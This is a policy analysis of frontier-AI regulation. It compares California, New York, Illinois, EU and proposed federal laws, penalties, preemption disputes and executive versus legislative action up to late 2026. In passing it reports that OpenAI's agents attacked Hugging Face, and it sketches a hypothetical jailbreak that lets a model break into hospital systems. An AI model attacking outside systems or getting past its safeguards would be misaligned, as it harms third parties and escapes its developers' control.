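The FRONTIER Act relies more on spending. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it spent at least $1 billion on AI development and had revenue above $50 million. The thresholds for a very large developer would be $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. A well-funded start-up would count as large once its sales passed $50 million. Before that, if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would have the duties of every frontier developer, such as publishing a report on each new model. It could also be subject to the government's emergency orders.

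Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, at US cloud prices. If an H200 chip costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40% of its peak speed, $100 million buys about 7 × 10^25 operations. If the price per operation halved, the same money would buy 1.4 × 10^26. The threshold in operations therefore rises as computing gets cheaper, which keeps older and weaker models out but also makes it easier for efficient developers to avoid the law.

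The rules for updating the thresholds differ. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can make them. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce official raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so Congress would have to act if cheaper models became dangerous. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold and can also designate individual models below it. These powers make the EU better prepared for efficient models but give its officials more discretion over who is covered.

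### What a violation can cost

The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company with turnover of €200 million faces a maximum fine of €15 million, because 3% would be only €6 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | EU maximum | California maximum, per violation |
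|---|---|---|---|
| €200m | €6m | €15m | None, because the developer isn't "large" |
| €500m | €15m | €15m | $1m, if revenue exceeds $500m |
| €20bn | €600m | €600m | $1m |

The maximum fine is never lower than €15 million, which is hard on smaller companies. That amount is 7.5% of turnover for the first company in the table, although the Commission can always impose less than the maximum.

The state penalties are much smaller than the European one. At its reported 2025 revenue of more than $20 billion, OpenAI took in $1 million in less than half an hour. California can multiply the penalty by the number of violations, but a court would need to find hundreds to reach the European figure. New York originally set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but its legislature then cut both by 90%, Morrison Foerster reported. AI Law Wiki's *New York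 RAISE Act Amendments* also lists a charge of $1,000 a day for failing to file disclosures, which would take almost three years to reach $1 million.

If complying with SB 53 would cause a week's delay that costs a developer more than $1 million in sales, the developer would save money by breaking the law and paying the penalty. It might still comply, because a proven violation would damage its reputation and could help an injured person win a negligence case. But a company that worries about its reputation and lawsuits already has some reason to be careful, so penalties matter most for companies that don't worry about them.

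Daily penalties are a simple way to make delay expensive. The FRONTIER Act allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so a report 30 days late could cost a developer $30 million.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which may be when the news became public, since Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

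The European Commission said that more than 30 companies had received requests for information, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). It did not name the companies, which included Chinese ones. Some requests went to leading developers and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. Others went to companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks.

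Lawyers describe the requests a little differently, with Mondaq calling them legally binding and Mätzler noting that they were titled "Simple request for information". The title probably makes little difference to the companies that received them. Companies may decline to answer a "simple" request about some other AI systems under the Act, but Article 91 obliges developers of general-purpose models to reply, and the Commission can fine those that don't.

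If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test a model itself and then require changes. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would remove a hosted model from the European market, but not copies of weights that people had already downloaded.

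By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the replies to its requests. A request is not a finding that a company broke the law, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance. In the first months, the Commission showed that it was willing to use its powers quickly, but not yet that it could make a reluctant developer change a model.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force in 2026, so New York and Illinois could not yet enforce theirs. California's act exempts developers' incident reports from public records law, so Californians can't see them. The first anonymised summary of the reports is due by 1 January 2027, but it may contain little if few events meet the act's narrow definition of an incident.

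The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without an AI statute because a 1914 law lets it pursue unfair or deceptive business practices. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

General consumer law is poorly suited to this. To call a practice unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. An attack that cost another company little would be hard to fit into that test. A false claim about a model's safety would be easier to pursue, but even then, a first case usually ends in an order to change the practice, with fines only if the company later breaks the order.

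### Attempts to override the state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can expressly bar states from regulating a subject. After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025, Trump's December order had to rely on lawsuits and the threat of withholding broadband money. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

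Butler is right about the president's own powers, but lawsuits can still pressure a state. The Justice Department intervened in a case that Elon Musk's xAI had brought against Colorado, as the law firm Pillsbury noted. Colorado's 2024 law aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help make important decisions, such as whom to hire, and did not specifically target frontier developers. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people. EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements.

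The lawsuits may have hastened this retreat, but Colorado's politicians had been unhappy with the law for at least a year and had already delayed it. Because the state changed the law, the case produced no ruling that the Justice Department could use against California. The department would have a difficult case there, because a state law's effects beyond its borders aren't enough to make it unconstitutional. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on the treatment of pigs, although most of the affected farmers were in other states.

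The FTC joined the effort on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. An agency uses a policy statement to explain how it reads the law, but courts don't have to agree.

In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a bill much like SB 53. State representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had proposed the bill, which also required developers to protect children who use chatbots. It passed a House committee without opposition. In February the White House wrote to the leader of the state senate that it was "an unfixable bill", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so Republican voters in his district, at least, didn't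 punish him for the bill.

### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Its three-year limit on state laws could have overridden all three frontier statutes, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states objected that companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake" (Roll Call, 2026).

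The two sponsors narrowed the clause when they introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits or incident reports. States would keep their laws on child protection, privacy and their own purchasing, and their attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal duties. The narrower clause won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

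In return, developers would face a stronger law than any state's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A preliminary order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new ones. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

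The bill would also cover more incidents than SB 53, because it would count loss of control over a model even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would probably not have covered it. The act excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order.

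On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. It would also require audits and disclosures when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Kill Switch Act had become law by the start of December, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the Congress that convenes in January 2027.

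### One national rule or state experiment

Supporters of a single national rule argue that a developer can't reasonably train one model for Illinois and another for Texas. According to Keith, Matt Schruers of CCIA told a panel on 1 December that states might define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules would hurt small businesses most. He cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may keep to do so.

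The state frontier laws don't seem to conflict with one another. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours satisfies both New York and California, and an audit for Illinois breaks no other state's law. Complying with all three should therefore cost about as much as complying with the strictest, plus some duplicate filing. Small businesses are mostly exempt. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the laws' common template as a route to a national standard, which it called "reverse federalism".

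A better argument for a national rule is that a cyberattack or an engineered virus would not stop at a state border, and that federal agencies have classified intelligence that California's emergency office lacks. One large state can also set policy for people who cannot vote in its elections. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

He defends state authority over matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and calls the states "laboratories of democracy". Illinois's audits fit that description, because Congress could see whether they uncover anything before requiring them nationwide. But the three state laws are otherwise nearly identical, so Congress would learn little else by comparing them, and the Illinois audits will produce no evidence until 2028. The more convincing reason to keep state laws is that Congress has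 repeatedly failed to pass its own. If Congress barred new state rules and its own law then proved too weak, the public would depend on the same Congress to fix it.

Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, and Trahan's rewritten bill would let states go further. Letting states go further would limit the damage from a weak federal law but would not give companies the uniformity they want. Courts would also have to decide which laws are "more protective". For example, federal law might give developers 15 days to report any loss of control, while a state gives them 72 hours but counts only incidents that injure someone. The state law is stricter on timing but narrower in scope, so a judge could reasonably rule either way unless the statute let courts compare each duty separately.

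## Executive action compared with legislation

The executive branch made most of the US government's decisions about frontier AI in 2026, while Congress passed no general AI law. Some scholars think modern government has to work this way when events move quickly. Others think rules this important need a vote in the legislature, even if that takes years.

### The case for executive action

Alexander Hamilton argued in *The Federalist 70* (1788) that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, dispatch" than a group. He also argued that voters can more easily tell whom to blame when one person is in charge, because members of a council can blame one another. But Hamilton was defending a single president against an executive council, and he left lawmaking to Congress. He thought quick decisions in a legislature were more often an evil than a benefit, because disagreement there makes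 people deliberate. His essay therefore supports carrying out laws vigorously more than it supports acting without them.

In *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (2009), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that before a crisis, legislators have little reason to spend time on a problem that voters don't yet feel. Once the crisis starts, legislatures are too large and too slow to manage it. Officials therefore act first, usually under old statutes written for other purposes. President Roosevelt regulated banks in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, and in 2008 the Federal Reserve rescued the insurer AIG under a law from 1932. Congress then grants most of the new powers that the executive requests, and the courts do "mop-up work".

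The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 under a 2018 export law, and the Pentagon excluded Anthropic partly under a 2018 procurement law. Judge Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's case, could not agree that it was "the scenario the Congress had in mind", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

The claim that Congress can't act during a crisis is weaker. Congress authorised military force a week after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and passed the Patriot Act in just over six weeks. In 2008 it approved $700 billion for the financial system about two weeks after the Treasury asked. Posner and Vermeule can reply that these laws mostly handed power to the president. But Congress voted within weeks once its members agreed that the matter was urgent, and they haven't yet agreed that AI is urgent.

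Posner and Vermeule's 2010 book *The Executive Unbound* argues that statutes and courts restrain presidents very little, even in normal times, and that presidents hold back because they need to stay popular and credible. According to Law & Liberty, the book says critics of executive power suffer from "tyrannophobia", an unjustified fear of dictatorship.

Huq (2012) concludes in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)* that legal and political limits on the executive work together. During the financial crisis, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson went down on one knee before House Speaker Nancy Pelosi to plead for legislation, which he would have had little reason to do if he could have ignored the law. Richard Pildes argues in a review of Posner and Vermeule's book that even a president who obeys the law only when it is advantageous will obey it far more often than the book implies (abstract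 in Election Law Blog, *Rick Pildes reviews Posner and Vermeule in the Harvard Law Review*).

The Fable 5 episode gives Posner and Vermeule some support. Customers, security specialists and allied governments complained, and Commerce withdrew its order without a court ruling. But public opinion can restrain officials only when people hear about a decision. Anthropic is a famous company and announced the order itself, while a small chip designer that receives a private letter may get no attention.

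Officials can also act on intelligence they can't discuss in public. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that Commerce acted partly because a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this. If the report is right, secrecy prevented the company from addressing one of the government's main worries. Congress can keep secrets too, since its intelligence committees regularly receive classified briefings.

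The executive also has more technical expertise than Congress. It employs the testers at CAISI and the National Security Agency, whereas Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But experts don't always make the executive's decisions. The November rule on rented chips came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, not from the export specialists at BIS. Hoefer doubts that the agencies can judge how much a new model adds to what attackers can already do.

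Finally, an official can correct a mistake the next day, while changing a statute takes another vote. But the official can also keep changing course. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 Trump raised a new tariff on Chinese goods from 34% to 84% within a week, and to 125% the day after. Such rapid changes made it very hard for importers to set prices.

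### The case for legislation

A statute has the consent of representatives who answer to different voters and whose votes are on record. Posner and Vermeule think this description is too flattering. Drawing on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, they describe modern legislators as bargaining along party lines behind closed doors and performing for the public on the floor. This is partly true, but bills are public, and people can object to them before they become law. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause after state lawmakers complained about an earlier draft. Nobody outside the government had a similar chance to comment on the Fable 5 letter.

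General rules also treat companies in the same position alike. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, if Anthropic's tests were right, it could find the same flaws as Fable 5. A rule based on what a model can do would have covered both or neither. Legislators can still favour a firm by choosing a threshold that exempts it, but competitors can read the bill and object.

Predictability depends on how clearly legislators write the rule. Suppliers are now unsure which contract terms the Pentagon might call a supply chain risk because the statute is vague. Two judges read its key word, "manipulate", broadly, and a third read it narrowly. Congress would help companies little if it replaced executive discretion with equally vague language.

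The durability of statutes has both benefits and drawbacks. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, so a developer that built a reporting system to comply with it may have wasted the money. A statute would probably have survived the change of president. But bad or outdated statutes also survive, and presidents can find new uses for them decades later.

### Four legal limits on the executive

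During the Korean War, President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952 because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power, according to the National Constitution Center's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

Justice Robert Jackson, a former attorney general, agreed with the result. He began his opinion in *Youngstown* by observing that undefined presidential powers offer "practical advantages" and pose "grave dangers". His test, which courts still use, compares the president's action with what Congress has done:

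- If Congress has authorised the action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has said nothing, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", where the answer is uncertain.
- If Congress has opposed the action, the president's power is at its "lowest ebb".

Commerce claims that ECRA, the export control law, authorised the Fable 5 letter. If a court decided that the act doesn't cover the use of a model on an American server, Commerce would have to rely on weaker presidential powers. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (vLex), Justice Felix Frankfurter suggested that a long executive practice, which Congress knew about and never questioned, could help to define those powers. That wouldn't help Commerce much, because its own opinions from 2009 to 2014 supported the opposite view.

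Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives the executive a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice Roberts applied the doctrine in the tariff case of February 2026. A 1977 emergency law lets the president "regulate" imports, and Trump claimed this let him set tariffs of any size for any length of time. Roberts pointed out that no president had used the law that way in half a century. The government had boasted that the tariffs would reduce the deficit by $4 trillion.

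Six justices ruled against the tariffs, but only three of them relied on the doctrine. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the law was enough. Roberts also rejected an exception for emergency statutes, quoting Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Four judges had dissented in the lower court, where Judge Richard Taranto called the law an "eyes-open congressional grant of broad emergency authority", according to The Daily Signal's *A Legal Analysis of the Supreme Court's Tariff Ruling*.

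The ruling threatens AI export controls less than it may seem to, because it concerned tariffs, which are taxes, and the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress. Roberts left open how the doctrine applies to other powers that affect foreign relations, and ECRA explicitly lets Commerce require licences. A permanent ECRA licensing system for every frontier model would be easier to challenge than one letter that lasted 18 days.

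For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, especially if the agency has held it consistently. This is another reason BIS's change of position on remote access could hurt it in court.

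But *Loper Bright* rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, and ECRA exempts export controls from judicial review under that act. Judges who interpret a law without deferring to the government can also still agree with it. The majority in Anthropic's case interpreted the word "manipulate" for itself and upheld the Pentagon's designation.

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerns informal government pressure on companies. The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, claimed that Maria Vullo, New York's top insurance regulator, had urged insurers to stop dealing with it and had hinted that she would go easier on those that cooperated. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

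A court might see Howard Lutnick's request to Sam Altman before the release of GPT-5.6 as coercive, even without an explicit threat, because Commerce had just acted against Anthropic. But OpenAI would have had to sue the department it was trying to please and show that delaying a model suppressed speech. It might also have gained little by winning, since a lower court held after the Supreme Court's decision that Vullo was immune from paying damages.

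### How deference on national security weakens the limits

Courts usually accept the government's predictions about danger because judges have no intelligence officers or military experts of their own. As a result, even when judges interpret a statute independently, they can lose most of their control over how officials apply it. For example, the D.C. Circuit found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk, and accepted that the matter was too urgent to let Anthropic reply first.

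Posner and Vermeule see such vague standards as evidence that administrative law barely binds the executive. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that vague standards give power to the courts because judges can adjust "the intensity of their scrutiny". Anthropic's cases support the review on this point, since Judge Lin examined the Pentagon's reasons closely and the D.C. Circuit did not. But the courts' power offers little reassurance to a company that can't predict how closely they will examine the government's reasons.

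Deference also makes *Vullo* harder to use. An official who calls a developer about a real security flaw can say that the call was about the flaw, and if the judge accepts the official's account of the danger, another motive will be hard to prove. Secret evidence makes this even harder, because the company can't rebut what it hasn't seen.

### How long each decision took

| Decision | Until it bound anyone | Until someone reviewed or corrected it |
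|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 letter | Immediately | 18 days, when Commerce lifted the controls |
| Pentagon's designations of Anthropic | Within days | 23 days until a court suspended one of them; 177 and 206 days to the two judgments |
| California's SB 53 | Almost a year after its introduction in January 2025 | Legislators amended it before passing it; the first yearly review is due by January 2027 |
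| EU rules for general-purpose models | Over four years from the first proposal to duties, and over five to enforcement powers | Legislators rewrote the proposal before passing it |

The Fable 5 letter was the quickest decision to be made and the quickest to be reversed. While in force, it cut off many people Commerce presumably did not want to stop, such as British safety researchers. A few days of consultation might have prevented some of this. The quick reversal was partly luck, because only Commerce could end the restriction and no deadline forced it to.

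The Pentagon's haste also left avoidable mistakes in its memo, and they became much harder to fix once officials were defending them in court. Importers waited even longer for a ruling. The first emergency tariffs came in February 2025, and the Supreme Court struck them down just over a year later.

California took almost two years, rather than one, if the count starts from SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. The transparency duties entered SB 53 only in July 2025, after the group had reported. Even so, the state ended up with a definition of a serious incident so narrow that it probably did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

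The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act came more than a year before ChatGPT and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators could add one because the law was still unfinished when those models became popular. The slow process also meant that Europe could not enforce the new duties until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

These figures are only partly comparable. Commerce could act in hours because Congress had already passed ECRA, while the European total includes the time spent creating the power. Once it had these powers, the Commission sent its first requests for information within about three weeks. A legislature can therefore vote on emergency powers in advance and still allow a quick response, if it can overcome the lack of motivation that Posner and Vermeule describe.

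### Emergency powers with legal limits

Congress has previously let presidents act quickly while requiring its consent for longer measures. One trade statute that Roberts cites lets the president impose an import surcharge of up to 15% for up to 150 days, and only Congress can extend it. Under the 1977 emergency law, by contrast, a president can renew an emergency every year, and Congress can end one against the president's wishes only with enough votes to override a veto. Dozens of these emergencies are still in force, including the first, which began with the Iranian hostage crisis in 1979.

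An expiry date restrains an official very little if the same official can renew the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could follow one 90-day suspension with another by making new findings. Requiring a judge or Congress to approve an extension would be a stronger limit.

If the government published its triggers, companies would know what can lead to an order. CAISI already tests models, but Hoefer notes that no published standard links its findings to restrictions. He describes two possible standards. Officials could act only when a model adds substantially to what attackers can already do, or whenever it has any dangerous ability. He expects agencies to drift towards the second, which covers far more models, because it is easier to administer.

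A trigger can describe the harm without predicting its cause. For example, it could cover any model that lets an unskilled person shut down a hospital's computers, whatever method the model uses. This helps answer Schmitt's objection to rules of this kind, quoted in Criddle (2010), *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law*, that "the precise details of an emergency cannot be anticipated". A separate power lasting only a few days could deal with dangers that fit no trigger.

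Officials who must write down their reasons when they act can't easily invent better ones later. Judge Lin could test the Pentagon's claims because Emil Michael had put them in a memo. Anthropic had much less to answer in the Fable 5 letter.

Courts can also move faster than they did for Anthropic. The Supreme Court decided *Youngstown* 55 days after Truman seized the mills. Aviation law provides an even faster initial review. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can immediately suspend a pilot's or an airline's certificate. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60.

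The Constitution may even require quick review if model weights count as speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state film censor had to either approve a film promptly or go to court and prove its case. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but would still build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for them.

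An independent agency could make the first decision with less political pressure, because its members serve fixed terms and the law lets the president dismiss them only for good cause. This protection has been weak recently. Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025, and its chairman now sits on his Super Intelligence Force. According to Huq, Posner and Vermeule themselves list independent commissions, bipartisan appointments and disclosure among the ways a president can earn public trust. A president who wants people to believe an order against a developer is about safety could voluntarily use all three.

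Licensed private auditors would add technical staff that the government lacks, but they also need supervision. Before the 2008 financial crisis, rating agencies paid by the sellers of mortgage securities gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. Auditors are better suited to checking a company's controls or testing a repair than to deciding at short notice whether to shut down a model.

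### A dangerous release, day by day

Suppose a statute lets an official suspend a model if government tests show that it can attack hospitals or utilities in ways that freely available models can't. The official must give reasons within a day, and a judge must hear any challenge within five days. The suspension ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it.

- **Day 1, Monday.** A developer releases a model that runs on its own servers.
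- **Day 3, Wednesday.** A researcher finds a prompt that gets past the safeguards and makes the model break into hospital record systems. CAISI starts to repeat the test, and runs the same ten tasks on the best freely available models.
- **Day 4, Thursday.** The new model completes eight tasks and the best older one completes two, so it meets the trigger. The developer says it needs a week to fix the problem and refuses to take the model offline. The official suspends it for all customers, foreign and American, except hospitals and other approved defenders.
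- **Day 5, Friday.** The developer receives full written reasons. The public gets a summary with the test results but not the dangerous prompt.
- **Day 9, Tuesday.** A judge hears the developer's challenge, partly in a closed session.
- **Day 12, Friday.** The developer submits a new filter, and an auditor chosen by the government begins to attack it.
- **Day 16, Tuesday.** The auditor reports that the filter stopped 97 of 100 attempts. The official lifts the order, which would otherwise have ended two days later.

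The model is offline for 12 days, not much less than the 18 days Fable 5 was offline. The difference is bigger if the official was wrong. If the developer shows on day 9 that an older model can also complete eight tasks with better instructions, the judge ends the order after five days. The developer doesn't have to bargain with the department that made the mistake.

The design would not stop criminals who found the prompt on day 1. Congress could let officials act before testing is complete, perhaps for 72 hours, but that would produce more wrongful suspensions. The statute should also bar a second order based on the same evidence, because an official could otherwise restart the time limit on day 18. None of this would work for a model whose weights the developer had published.

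### When single orders become a general rule

Hoefer argues that each enforcement decision sets a precedent and that "the accumulated precedents begin to function like a rule". OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 in June supports his argument. The Pentagon's designation could have a similar effect. National Law Review points out that a power usually aimed at hostile suppliers can now reach domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with the government's needs, so other suppliers may drop such restrictions without being ordered to.

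Making policy one case at a time can be legitimate. Judges have always developed the common law this way, and the Supreme Court decided in 1947 that agencies may often choose between individual cases and general rules. The FTC built many of its privacy standards through settlements with individual companies. It publishes its complaints and settlements, so other companies can learn from them and critics can dispute them, which they can't do with private letters to developers.

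The excuse that there was no time to write a rule also weakens with each order. In Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis*, Philip Wallach calls the government's response "adhocracy" because officials never settled on clear principles. He finds this understandable in March 2008, when the Federal Reserve was rushing to save the investment bank Bear Stearns, but harder to accept later. Commerce was arguably in a similar position on 12 June, but by December it had had almost six months to propose a public standard for restricting models.

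### Whether inaction amounts to choosing autonomy

Congress considered several AI bills in 2026 and passed none of the main ones. An opponent of regulation might say that Congress chose to leave developers alone. Sometimes that is fair, because the framers of the Constitution deliberately made laws hard to pass, and a proposal that can't pass both chambers doesn't become law some other way.

The states passed their own AI laws after the Senate refused to block them in 2025, and the Commerce Department and the Pentagon used powers from older statutes. When Congress does nothing, these arrangements stay in place, so developers in 2026 had some autonomy but were also subject to more executive discretion.

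The effect of congressional silence also depends on what an earlier Congress decided. Most of the Defense Production Act expires if Congress does nothing, but a national emergency continues as long as the president keeps renewing it. Courts treat a refusal differently from silence. In 1947 Congress considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes, and this counted against Truman five years later. If Congress voted down a licensing system for AI models, a president who created one anyway would be in a much weaker legal position than one who acted while Congress was still debating.

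Members of Congress may also have political reasons to stay silent. Posner and Vermeule cite research suggesting that legislators fail to check presidents partly to avoid blame when things go badly. A member who never votes on AI can criticise the president both for restricting a useful model and for failing to restrict a dangerous one. Staying silent is still a choice, but it leaves the decision about whether to restrict models more to the executive than to the developers.
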